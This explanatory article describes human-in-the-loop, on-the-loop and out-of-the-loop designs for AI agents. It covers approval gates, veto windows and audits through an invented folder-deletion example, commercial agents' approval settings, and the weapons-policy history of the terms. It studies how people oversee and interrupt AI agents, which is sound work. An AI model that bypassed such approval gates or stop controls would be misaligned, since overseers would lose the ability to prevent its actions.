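# Human-in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop designs for AI agents

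## What the three designs are

Human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop are three ways of dividing control between an AI agent and the people responsible for it. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling software tools, for example to search a file system, run a command or fill in a form. Some steps only fetch information. Steps that change something outside the agent, such as deleting a file or sending an email, are called actions. The three designs differ in what a person can do about an action before it takes effect.

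With a human in the loop, the agent's action happens only if a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the action happens by default while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene between the agent's decision and the action's effect. If the person does nothing, the action waits in the first design and goes ahead in the other two.

The three terms are older than language models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces them to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and people still use them in conflicting senses. *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, calls the three designs management by consent, management by exception and full automation.

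### How an agent acts

A language model can write "delete this folder," but it can't delete the folder itself. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, carries out, delays or blocks the actions the model requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own."

The harness and the model work in a cycle. The harness sends the model a task, together with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one takes. The model returns either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as the folder-deleting tool and the name of a folder. The harness runs the operation and sends the result back to the model, along with everything that came before, and the model uses this to produce its next request. In Anthropic's version, the harness continues as long as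 each reply carries a marker showing that the model is requesting a tool. Any other marker ends the cycle, whether the model has finished, refused or reached a length limit.

The three designs differ in what the harness does between the model's request and its execution. The harness can run the request at once, hold it and show it to someone, wait a fixed time, or drop it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) summarizes the arrangement: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." The environment is whatever the tools can reach, such as files, mailboxes and live services.

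Instructing a model to check with a person before deleting anything does not put a person in the loop. If the model skips the check and requests the deletion, a harness with no rule of its own will carry it out. Anthropic explains in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the program enforces the permission rules, while written instructions affect only what the model attempts.

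The developer also has to be able to intervene in the gap. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. A developer who uses one of these ordinarily sees the request and the result together, after the tool has run, so there is no point at which a person could approve the request. For tools that run on the developer's side, Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes a ready-made version of the cycle that executes each tool as soon as the model calls it, and tells developers who want human approval to write the cycle by hand. If a developer uses the ready-made version and adds nothing, the agent therefore doesn't wait for anyone's approval.

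### One job under each design

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to delete unused storage folders and email their owners. The agent reads through the company's storage and selects 400 folders, 6 of which are in use. It deletes one every 3 seconds and emails the folder's owner immediately afterwards, so the job takes 20 minutes. The company can recover a deleted folder for 24 hours but cannot recall the emails.

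The agent makes its mistake while reading, before it has changed anything. The company's options for dealing with the mistake depend on where it has put its administrator in the process.

Suppose it has put her in the loop. The harness holds the agent's request to delete the first folder and shows it to her. This is an **approval gate**, a point at which the harness holds an action until a person approves it. If she is at lunch, all 400 folders stay intact and the job waits for her answer. She can answer folder by folder or for the whole list, and the work proceeds at her pace rather than the agent's. When she refuses to delete one of the six, that folder is kept. She has used a **veto**, the power to prevent an action before it takes effect, by withholding approval or by objecting in time.

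The gate guarantees her only the opportunity to decide. If she approves everything without looking, the six folders go, and she still counts as having been in the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the designs by cause and effect and accept this consequence. They count a sign-off as a gate if the process cannot proceed without it, however routine it has become. They call the person on the loop a "switch", someone who can redirect a process that would run without her.

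Suppose the administrator only watches as deletions appear on her screen. About halfway through, she recognises the name of a folder that her own team uses and presses stop. This is an **interruption**, which stops a running agent and so prevents later actions but does not undo completed ones. It saves about 200 folders, including any of the six that the agent had not yet reached. She restores the folder she recognised, but its owner has already received the email, and any of the six that were deleted earlier without her noticing are still gone. If she had been at lunch, the agent would have deleted all 400 folders and sent all 400 emails before she returned.

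A person on the loop is in a better position if the design includes a **veto window**, a fixed delay before the agent starts, during which she may object and silence counts as approval. The harness might show the administrator the list of 400 and start after the delay unless she objects. If she is at her desk, she can remove the six before anything happens, and their owners get no email. The window doesn't help if she is at lunch, because the agent will start without her having seen the list.

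On a screen, a veto window and an approval gate can look nearly identical. Google's coding agent, Jules, draws up a plan and offers the user a button to approve it, as an approval gate would, but according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, Jules will eventually approve the plan itself, on a timer, if the user navigates away. The two designs are adjacent on the best-known scale of automation, a ten-step list by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, reprinted in 1999 in Dekker and Woods's *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. At step five, the machine executes its suggestion if the supervisor approves. At step six, it gives the supervisor a limited time to veto before it executes automatically. At step seven, it executes and then informs the supervisor. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats its most important break as one more increment, because the outcome of doing nothing reverses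 between steps five and six. They seem right, since the administrator at lunch would lose no folders at step five and all of them at step six.

Finally, suppose the company schedules the job for two in the morning and gives nobody a way to stop it. The agent finishes by twenty past two, and the administrator reads the log when she gets in. This is a **post hoc audit**, a review of actions after they have taken effect. If she spots the six, she can restore them because less than a day has passed, but she couldn't if the job had run on a Friday night and she read the log on Monday.

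Baum and Laux would class this reviewer as asynchronously on the loop, because she can still change how the system behaves next time. They are clear that she cannot change the decision already made. For them, it matters whether she can act before the output takes effect, however slow the review. If the agent had queued its 400 deletions overnight and waited for her to release the batch, she would have been reviewing in time. It did not wait, so she was out of the loop for all 400. The six folders can be recovered because the storage system has a 24-hour recovery period, which it would have under any design.

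The emails have no such protection, so the company's choice of design is their only safeguard. They may also do some good, because an owner who reads that the company has just deleted a folder she was using will probably complain, quite possibly before anyone opens the log.

### One agent usually mixes the designs

Each run above uses a single design, but most real systems mix them. A more typical set-up for the storage agent would let it read files freely, make it ask before deleting, and leave its other actions to an audit. A person would then be in the loop for some actions and out of the loop for others, so saying that the agent "has a human in the loop" would be true only of deletions.

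*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook, recommends that an agent stop and hand over to a person if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds a set limit. The agent selected the six folders because it took them to be unused, so it may well estimate a high chance of success even for the deletions that are wrong. Deleting a folder also costs almost nothing, so whether the agent hands over depends on the list. The textbook's list includes deleting files, sending emails and making purchases. In the invented company, a deletion can be undone for a day and an email can never be undone, yet the typical set-up requires approval for deletions and only audits emails afterwards. If a person refuses a deletion, the model might also drop the matching email, but nothing in the harness would make it do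 so.

Commercial agents differ in which actions need the user's approval. Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as those for listing a directory or searching a file, without asking. In manual mode, it asks before running most other commands, and the user can answer yes, no, or yes and don't ask again for commands of that kind. For a shell command, that last answer also applies to future sessions in the same project. It removes the approval step for a whole class of actions, and the user is then on the loop for those actions if she keeps watching and out of the loop if she doesn't.

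OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, decides whether an action needs approval mainly by where it takes place. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a preset in which the agent automatically reads and edits files and runs commands inside its working directory, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Calls to outside tools always need approval if the tool's own description labels them destructive, so this protection depends on whoever wrote the description. Codex can also export a record of approval decisions and tool results for later review. The export is off by default, so a company that relies on auditing actions nobody approved beforehand should check that it is on.

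Office agents also mix the designs. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes one that stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system, while the user follows its progress live. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, from 2025, combined even more of them. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, it needed the user's input for certain tasks, such as checking out a shopping cart, but in some other cases it could ask for feedback and continue without an answer. The user could pause or stop it at any time.

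At the far end, some builders plan for hardly any human checking. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, reviewed fifty published specifications for unattended coding agents and recorded how each verifies that the work is done. Thirty-five relied mainly on automatic tests or fixed rules, and one relied mainly on a person. These counts cover only the final check, so any of the thirty-five could still require human approval at a risky step.

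It is harder to say how common each design is. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through Claude. It found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way" and that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model made those judgements one call at a time, and privacy limits kept Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data by hand. "In some way" could also cover anything from a person who must approve every call to one who occasionally glances at the screen. The 73% is best read as a rough upper limit on the share of calls that waited for a person's approval, and even that assumes the model did not miss many approvals that happened outside its view.

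The same study has firmer data on Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. Users there change the design themselves as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to more than 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The reasons for the interruptions only partly fit that account. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Users who move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop supervision do interrupt the agent, but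 these figures don't show how often they do so in time to prevent a harmful action.

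## How the loop terms passed from control engineering and weapons policy to software agents

The "loop" in "human in the loop" originally meant a feedback loop, the basic device of control engineering. A thermostat measures the room temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heater on or off, and measures again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each correction becomes the next input. A toaster on a timer has an open loop because it heats for two minutes regardless of how brown the bread is.

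A person can take the thermostat's place. A driver sees her car drifting, turns the wheel and looks again, so she makes every correction herself. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) recounts that M. J. Pedelty, in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the American military to give up the phrase, and his article gathers much of its history.

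Aircraft designers used the term "man in the loop" for simulations in which a real pilot flew a simulated aircraft. They could write equations for how an aircraft responds to its controls, but a pilot's reactions are much harder to write down, so they used a real pilot instead. The phrase meant that signals passed through a person, not that the person's permission was required. If the pilot let go of the stick, the simulated aircraft flew on uncorrected, whereas an agent held at an approval gate waits until somebody answers.

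Thomas Sheridan, who drew up the ten-step scale of automation, gave engineers a way to describe a person who is less involved than the pilot. In the 1960s, he and William Ferrell studied how people operate a mechanical arm from far away. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so an operator on Earth steering an arm there by hand has to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and move again. Sheridan and Ferrell proposed putting a computer at the far end and sending it a goal instead, such as picking up a particular rock. The computer uses sensors to guide the arm by itself until it has the rock or gets stuck. Meanwhile, the operator reads its reports and can change the goal or take over.

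Sheridan called this **supervisory control**. A person sets goals, and a computer closes a fast inner loop with the task. The person and the computer form a slower outer loop. An AI agent fits this description well. Its inner loop is the cycle of tool requests and results, which can repeat many times before the user sees anything. The user is in the outer loop as soon as she types a task, but she is in the inner loop only if the harness pauses for her.

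### The Air Force moves people onto the loop

Military writers brought in a different loop from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot. He described combat as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, which the military calls the OODA loop. DiNapoli points out that engineers applied loop language to automated systems before Boyd, though many people now treat the engineering loop and Boyd's as the same. In a feedback loop, the person is a component that carries a signal, whereas Boyd's loop is the fighter's own thinking, and a machine enters it by taking over some of the steps.

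*United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) uses the loop in Boyd's sense. Section 4.6, on the path to autonomy, begins by claiming that technology is moving from supporting people to participating in every step of the cycle. The plan expects that by 2047 machines will complete the cycle in microseconds or nanoseconds, reducing it to perceiving and acting. "Increasingly humans will no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'," it says, and it explains the second phrase as monitoring the execution of certain decisions.

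They treated the shift as an open question. Before a machine could make lethal decisions, political and military leaders would have to decide whether it should have that ability, in which circumstances, within what limits, and who would answer for its mistakes. Commanders would set the degree of autonomy by type of mission, and sometimes by phase, much as they set rules of engagement for their personnel. People would keep the power to override a system or change its level of autonomy "instantaneously".

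That last promise is hard to reconcile with the forecast of nanoseconds. A person who needs even half a second to press a key can't stop an engagement that a machine decides on in a microsecond, only the next one. The plan calls this an override, which sounds more like a veto than the power to interrupt that it gives the person on the loop.

Besides speed, the planners wanted to reduce staffing. For the near term, they proposed that one crew control several aircraft, still "with man in the loop", and expected this to cut the number of operators needed for transit flights by up to 40%. Companies that let one employee supervise several coding agents want a similar saving.

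### What US weapons policy requires

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Many later writers, including DiNapoli, repeat its definitions of the three terms. Human-in-the-loop weapons are "robots that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command". On-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override their actions. Out-of-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force with no human input or interaction.

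Each definition is based on what the person can do, much like the definitions now used for AI agents. They leave unclear what counts as out of the loop, because somebody has always given a weapon some input, if only by switching it on. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considered a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. By the same reasoning, a user who types a task and walks away would be out of the loop too. Human Rights Watch argued that an on-the-loop weapon is really an out-of-the-loop one if supervision is limited enough.

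The US Defense Department issued its own policy, Directive 3000.09, in the same month and revised it in 2023. The directive divides weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A subclass of autonomous weapons lets an operator watch and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. That subclass is on the loop by Human Rights Watch's definition. Semi-autonomous weapons are only roughly in the loop, because the operator selects targets before activation and may have no say afterwards.

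The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no fixed amount and does not require a human in the loop. According to DiNapoli, the loop appears nowhere in the department's policy. A commander can exercise judgment when deciding whether to deploy a weapon, where, and against what kind of target, so a weapon that then fires without further human approval can still comply. Most of the directive's safeguards come before the weapon is in use, such as realistic testing and controls that a trained operator can readily understand.

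Officials often talk as though the directive required a human in the loop. In 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". The Defense Department's account attributed this requirement to the rules of engagement, which commanders issue for particular operations and can change. Three years later, Craig Martell, then the department's chief digital and AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. The two statements are compatible if Pelini was describing an operational rule, but neither is evidence of what the directive requires.

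The directive also covers only weapon systems. DiNapoli describes three American systems, demonstrated in 2020, that work in sequence. The first gathers intelligence, the second recognises threats and generates coordinates, and the third pairs each target with a weapon. None of them is a weapon system, so the directive does not govern them, even though together they carry out most of the steps leading to a strike.

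For nuclear weapons, the US government did write the phrase into policy. A 2024 White House framework barred federal agencies from using AI with the aim of removing a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The ban covers actions that inform the decision as well as those that carry it out. The loop is easy to identify here because there is one decision and only the president can make it. The quoted wording requires a person to be present but sets no minimum for how well they must understand a warning or how long they must have to think.

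### Meaningful human control as a rival standard

Campaigners and diplomats have tried to supply what the loop terms omit. In 2014, Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons and humanitarian law, proposed **meaningful human control** in a briefing paper for an international meeting on autonomous weapons. Article 36 argued that international law already assumes people control when, where and how weapons are used, and with what effects. It gave the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. She is in the loop because nothing fires without her, but Article 36 says she has no meaningful control.

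States have never agreed on a definition. DiNapoli compares four proposals:

| Proposed by | What control requires | Must a person be able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area, and time to deliberate | Yes, by rapidly suspending or aborting the attack |
| Center for a New American Security, 2015 | Informed, conscious decisions, enough information to judge lawfulness, a tested weapon and trained operators | No |
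| Article 36, 2016 | Predictable technology, accurate information for the user, timely judgement and accountability | Yes, there must be a potential for timely intervention |
| International Committee of the Red Cross, 2017 | Predictability, understanding of the weapon, and limits on its tasks, targets, area and time of operation | Yes, through supervision |

The last column shows the main disagreement. DiNapoli thinks that requiring a person to be able to intervene is too narrow and conflicts with what states do, since at least 30 countries already use defensive weapons that can act faster than their operators. He proposes that control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. The person can do this as a designer and tester, an operator or a supervisor, and less involvement in one role calls for more in another. He compares the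 supervisor to someone making popcorn in a microwave, who can't control any single kernel but can stop the oven when she smells burning.

### The case for replacing the loop, and the case for keeping it

DiNapoli first objects that nobody can say where a loop begins and ends. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if the loop is the whole task of driving, because she steers and decides when to turn the system on, but she is on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance. He finds the same ambiguity in the Air Force's planned "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that takes direction from a pilot flying nearby. A pilot who gives a general instruction may be in the loop for the mission but out of the loop for a particular shot.

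He also objects that the terms set no minimum for what the person contributes. Three law professors, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, listed nine roles that people play in automated decisions, including correcting errors, slowing a process down, taking the blame and preserving a job. A person in any of the nine can pass for a human in the loop. The role can be very small. An operator of the Army's C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, certifies the target but has so little time that some writers say she is not in the loop at all. Others said much the same of the Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

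Loop language also draws attention to whoever is at the controls when something goes wrong. In August 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Steering had passed unintentionally from one station on the bridge to another, and the crew, confused about who had it, did not regain control in time. In its first report, the Navy blamed the crew's complacency and overconfidence. Federal accident investigators later found that the design of the new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy charged the captain and a chief petty officer, while nobody who had developed or installed the system faced any known consequences. DiNapoli's last objection, a related one, is that the terms treat the machine as fixed and the person's place as the thing to be decided.

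These are good reasons to distrust the bare claim that a system has a human in the loop, but weaker reasons to drop the term. The cruise-control puzzle largely disappears once somebody names the action, which is why Baum and Laux define the terms causally, by whether a process can go ahead without the person. The car brakes without waiting for the driver, so she is on the loop for braking, though she is in it for steering. DiNapoli accepts that loops may be useful for describing isolated, well-defined decisions, and he reports that supporters value the terms because they give regulators a framework. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, from whom he takes several of his criticisms, still write of "complex human-in-the-loop systems".

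DiNapoli's own standard can also be met when nobody is able to stop a wrong shot. Later in the article, he returns to the C-RAM in its fully automatic mode and endorses the argument that people still control it because engineers wrote their judgement into its software. They may well have done so, but nobody can stop the gun if it is about to fire at the wrong object. The Red Cross shares the worry and is not certain that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control during operation. The loop terms more directly address whether a person could have stopped a given action, while meaningful human control better addresses whether she would have known to stop it. A designer needs to answer both questions and can use both vocabularies.

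### Where the rules stood in late 2026

American policy was moving towards on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop designs during 2026, though officials still spoke of keeping a human in the loop. In April, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries the story. The doctrine calls current systems "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

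The official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future, so both can be right. The doctrine also shifts the meaning of the phrase from whose command an action needs, which was Human Rights Watch's test, to who starts the action. A machine that proposes a strike and waits for approval would be in the loop by Human Rights Watch's test, but its category is unclear under the doctrine's wording.

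Directive 3000.09 was under revision as well. At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst said that the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". She said the budget request for one autonomous-warfare group had risen from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reported that a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. That deadline fell in September, so a later edition may have replaced the 2023 text.

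Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Senate failed to open debate on the bill on July 14, and the House passed its own version on July 22 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

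The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, extended their talks on autonomous weapons again in Geneva in November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of the year. About 100 countries favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

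The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, describes the result as a softened agreement, with the new deadline in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and neither "in the loop" nor "meaningful human control" has a definition that binds the states most likely to build them.

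### From one grave decision to hundreds of small ones

The terms were still ambiguous when they entered AI guidance. Crootof, Kaminski and Price found that regulators of algorithms tend to call a person a human in the loop if she is involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm. That covers both a bank employee who must sign off on every loan and one who may step in if she notices a problem. This usage loses the distinction that the Air Force and Human Rights Watch had drawn between "in" and "on" the loop.

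Guidance for AI agents has revived the distinction between in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), sets out research priorities agreed among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and a companion report gives ten principles for managing the risks of agents. According to the tenth, on human oversight, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action" as agents carry out longer chains of actions. It calls instead for human decisions at defined points, which deployers should choose according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The methods it lists include approval in the loop, monitoring on the loop, reviewing actions in batches and using AI to assist the reviewer.

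Several governments and companies have adopted similar mixtures. Singapore's AI governance framework for agents lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to supervise it actively on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a simple confirmation and a fuller hand-over that lets the person change the details of an action before it runs. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject a tool call.

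When the loop terms passed from weapons policy to software agents, they had to cover many more decisions. Weapons policy mostly concerned whether a person would make one grave decision, whether to use force against a target, while an office agent makes hundreds of small decisions. If the storage company's administrator spent 15 seconds on each of the 400 folders, her part alone would turn a 20-minute job into one of at least an hour and 40 minutes, and she would be tempted to skim well before the end. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person, and Anthropic and Perplexity have both warned that people who see too many prompts start approving them without looking.

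Weapons do not always fit the older picture either. William Marra and Sonia McNeil, whom DiNapoli cites, observed in 2012 that a machine may go through its loop hundreds or thousands of times in one mission. But the act that most worried people was easy to recognise in advance because it involved firing a weapon. A software agent's most harmful action may look like all its others. For example, the command that deletes a folder in use differs from the one that deletes an abandoned folder only in the folder's name.

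Software designers have an easier task than weapons planners in two ways. The harness usually has a definite place to put a person, and some actions, unlike a missile strike, can be undone. The Consensus includes reversal in its eighth principle, interruptibility, under which people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. If an action is minor and easily reversed, letting the agent proceed and repairing the occasional mistake may be a better use of a person's time than approving every step.

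The Consensus also recommends graduated autonomy, meaning that developers use evidence of an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. The Air Force planners similarly wrote in 2009 that trust in autonomous systems would grow incrementally. The storage agent chose correctly for 394 of its 400 folders, or 98.5%. A manager who looked only at that figure might stop requiring approval for deletions, but whether she should depends on what was in the other six folders and whether the company can recover them.

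## Working out what "human in the loop" means in a given claim

The storage company might buy its next agent from a supplier that advertises "a human in the loop". The manager would probably take this to mean that the agent waits for someone's approval before it deletes anything, but the supplier could mean at least five other things.

Some of them happen before any customer runs the agent. In **active learning**, a system in training picks out the examples it is least certain about and a person labels them, so the supplier may have paid someone to mark a few hundred doubtful folders as used or unused. Developers also train models on preference ratings. A person picks the better of two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like it. Engineers also use the phrase for tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has had air traffic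 controllers direct simulated traffic to try out new automated procedures. This work may improve the product, but none of these people is present when the agent deletes a customer's folder.

The remaining uses of the phrase concern a person's role while the agent is running. The person may have to approve an action, as the administrator did at her approval gate. Or they may only be able to override the system, like the manager in an example from Baum and Laux who could in theory reverse an algorithm's hiring recommendation, though the process doesn't wait for him to decide. Or they may be there because the company needs someone to hold accountable. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes Tesla's driver-assistance system handing control back to the driver milliseconds before a crash. The driver can do nothing useful in that time, but Elon Musk, the company's chief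 executive, could still claim that the software was off at the time of the crash.

### A test based on cause and effect

Baum and Laux's causal definitions can sort these cases by whether the process would still produce its output without the person. If it wouldn't, she is in the loop, and they call her role *constitutive* because she is part of what produces the decision. If it would, but she could step in to prevent, change or override the output, or to alter the process itself, she is on the loop and her role is *corrective*.

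By this test, the person labelling folders is in the loop for the training process but not for the process that deletes folders. The hiring manager is on the loop. The Tesla driver is out of the loop for the crash, because she could not have changed it in those milliseconds.

The test also separates a required sign-off from watching without intervening. The job waits for the sign-off, but someone who watches the deletions and does nothing makes no causal difference to them. Baum and Laux still see some value in her watching, because an attentive person would have stopped a bad deletion, so the ones she lets through carry a kind of endorsement. That holds only if she would have noticed a bad deletion, which isn't the case if she is reading email on another screen.

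When a watcher steps in, the outcome depends on her just as it would on an approver. So a supplier's demonstration in which an employee blocks a bad deletion can't show whether the customer is getting a design with a watcher or one with an approver. A demonstration in which nobody responds would show this, because the deletion would go ahead under a watcher but not under an approver.

Corrective control comes in three modes, which differ in when the person acts:

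- **Synchronous**: she watches the agent and can intervene before an output takes effect.
- **Asynchronous**: she reviews its work later, perhaps from a weekly log, and changes how it will behave in future.
- **Anticipatory**: she sets limits in advance, such as which folders the agent may touch, and revises them as she learns how it behaves.

Baum and Laux distinguish the anticipatory mode from ordinary engineering, where any design choice also constrains what a system does later. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets limits on a live system in a particular setting and can revisit them. They expect this mode to remain workable for agents that act too fast and too often for anyone to watch.

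The administrator who read her log the next morning was on the loop only in the asynchronous sense. A supplier could therefore follow these definitions and advertise "a human on the loop" when an employee only reads the logs on Fridays. The person reading them might not work for the customer, since the definitions also cover an engineer at the supplier who studies logs from many customers and adjusts the product. Limits set in advance can do more. A harness that blocks the agent from the finance department's folders will protect them at two in the morning, but it won't protect a folder that is still in use somewhere the agent has permission to work.

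Baum and Laux also distinguish arrangements by whether the person's judgement is independent of the machine. In a *complementary* arrangement, the person could in principle reach the same judgement by other means, as when a judge reads a defendant's risk score alongside the rest of the case. In a *hybrid* arrangement, the person's judgement depends on the system, as when a surgeon uses a display that marks tissue boundaries she can't otherwise see. Both the judge and the surgeon are in the loop, so cause and effect alone don't distinguish the two arrangements.

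People on the loop differ in the same way. A warehouse supervisor can check robots against what the cameras show him. An intensive-care doctor who has worked with an early-warning system for years may have absorbed its criteria for which patients are in danger, and she still applies them when she overrides it. This arrangement has been called precarious, because a check needs some independence from the thing it checks. The storage administrator has a milder version of the problem. She knows her own team's folders, but for everyone else's she may have only the agent's note that a folder is unused.

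### The answer depends on which process is meant

Whether a person is in the loop depends on which process is meant, and the same person can have several positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless she objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than she could react. She is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. She has no real-time role in emergency braking, though she may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

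With AI agents, this puzzle usually arises when someone approves a plan. Say a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a project. The agent proposes to remove unused code, clean up the database and run the tests, and she agrees. It then runs 60 commands, one of which deletes a table that the company still needs. She was in the loop for the plan, because the agent waited for her approval before starting. She was on the loop for the deletion if she could see the command coming and stop it, and out of the loop if she couldn't. She could have prevented the loss by rejecting the plan, but "clean up the database" gave her no particular reason to. The supplier can truthfully say that a human approved the work, even though nobody asked her about the table.

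Crootof and colleagues adopt the regulators' usual definition, which covers only people involved in a particular decision. They call it misleading, though, because it leaves out the engineers who set a system's confidence thresholds, the people who choose its training data and the managers who order staff to use it. They have a point about responsibility. But the narrow definition is more useful, because if all these people count as humans in the loop, every system has some and a buyer learns nothing from the phrase.

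### Whether approval is the strongest form of oversight

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a system and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They argue that oversight in this sense is a form of on-the-loop control, and they reject the common assumption that requiring approval is the strictest form of oversight and watching a weaker substitute. The overseer stands outside the process that an approver is part of. Having a human in the loop therefore doesn't guarantee oversight, since that person may click "approve" on everything.

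They are right that a gate doesn't guarantee judgement, but they compare a well-prepared watcher with a careless approver. If the same administrator has the same information and time in both designs, the gate protects at least as well. If her attention lapses at the gate, the folder stays where it is, whereas if it lapses while she is watching, the folder is gone. Watching can protect better only if the gate makes her a worse judge, for instance because 400 requests wear her down. Baum and Laux suggest that someone whose job is to keep the process moving may also lose her critical distance from it.

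Their stricter claim, that an overseer as such is never a necessary link, doesn't follow from their definition. An administrator who has trained for the job, studies each proposed deletion and refuses the bad ones seems to meet that definition, yet the process can't continue until she decides. They would reply that she has two roles, approving as part of the process and overseeing it from outside. This distinction is coherent, but it separates roles rather than designs, and it is no reason to replace an approval gate with a stop button.

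The accompanying practical advice is sound. Where the approver is the only plausible overseer, the recommendation is to have someone independent review patterns across many decisions, and to have the system show the approver where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

### What European law asks for

Much of the confusion comes from two European laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on someone if they are "based solely on automated processing". People often read this as requiring a human in the loop. As worded, the restriction depends on whether a person took part, so a perfunctory sign-off might seem enough to avoid it. Kaminski, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, argued in earlier work that the person's involvement must be meaningful.

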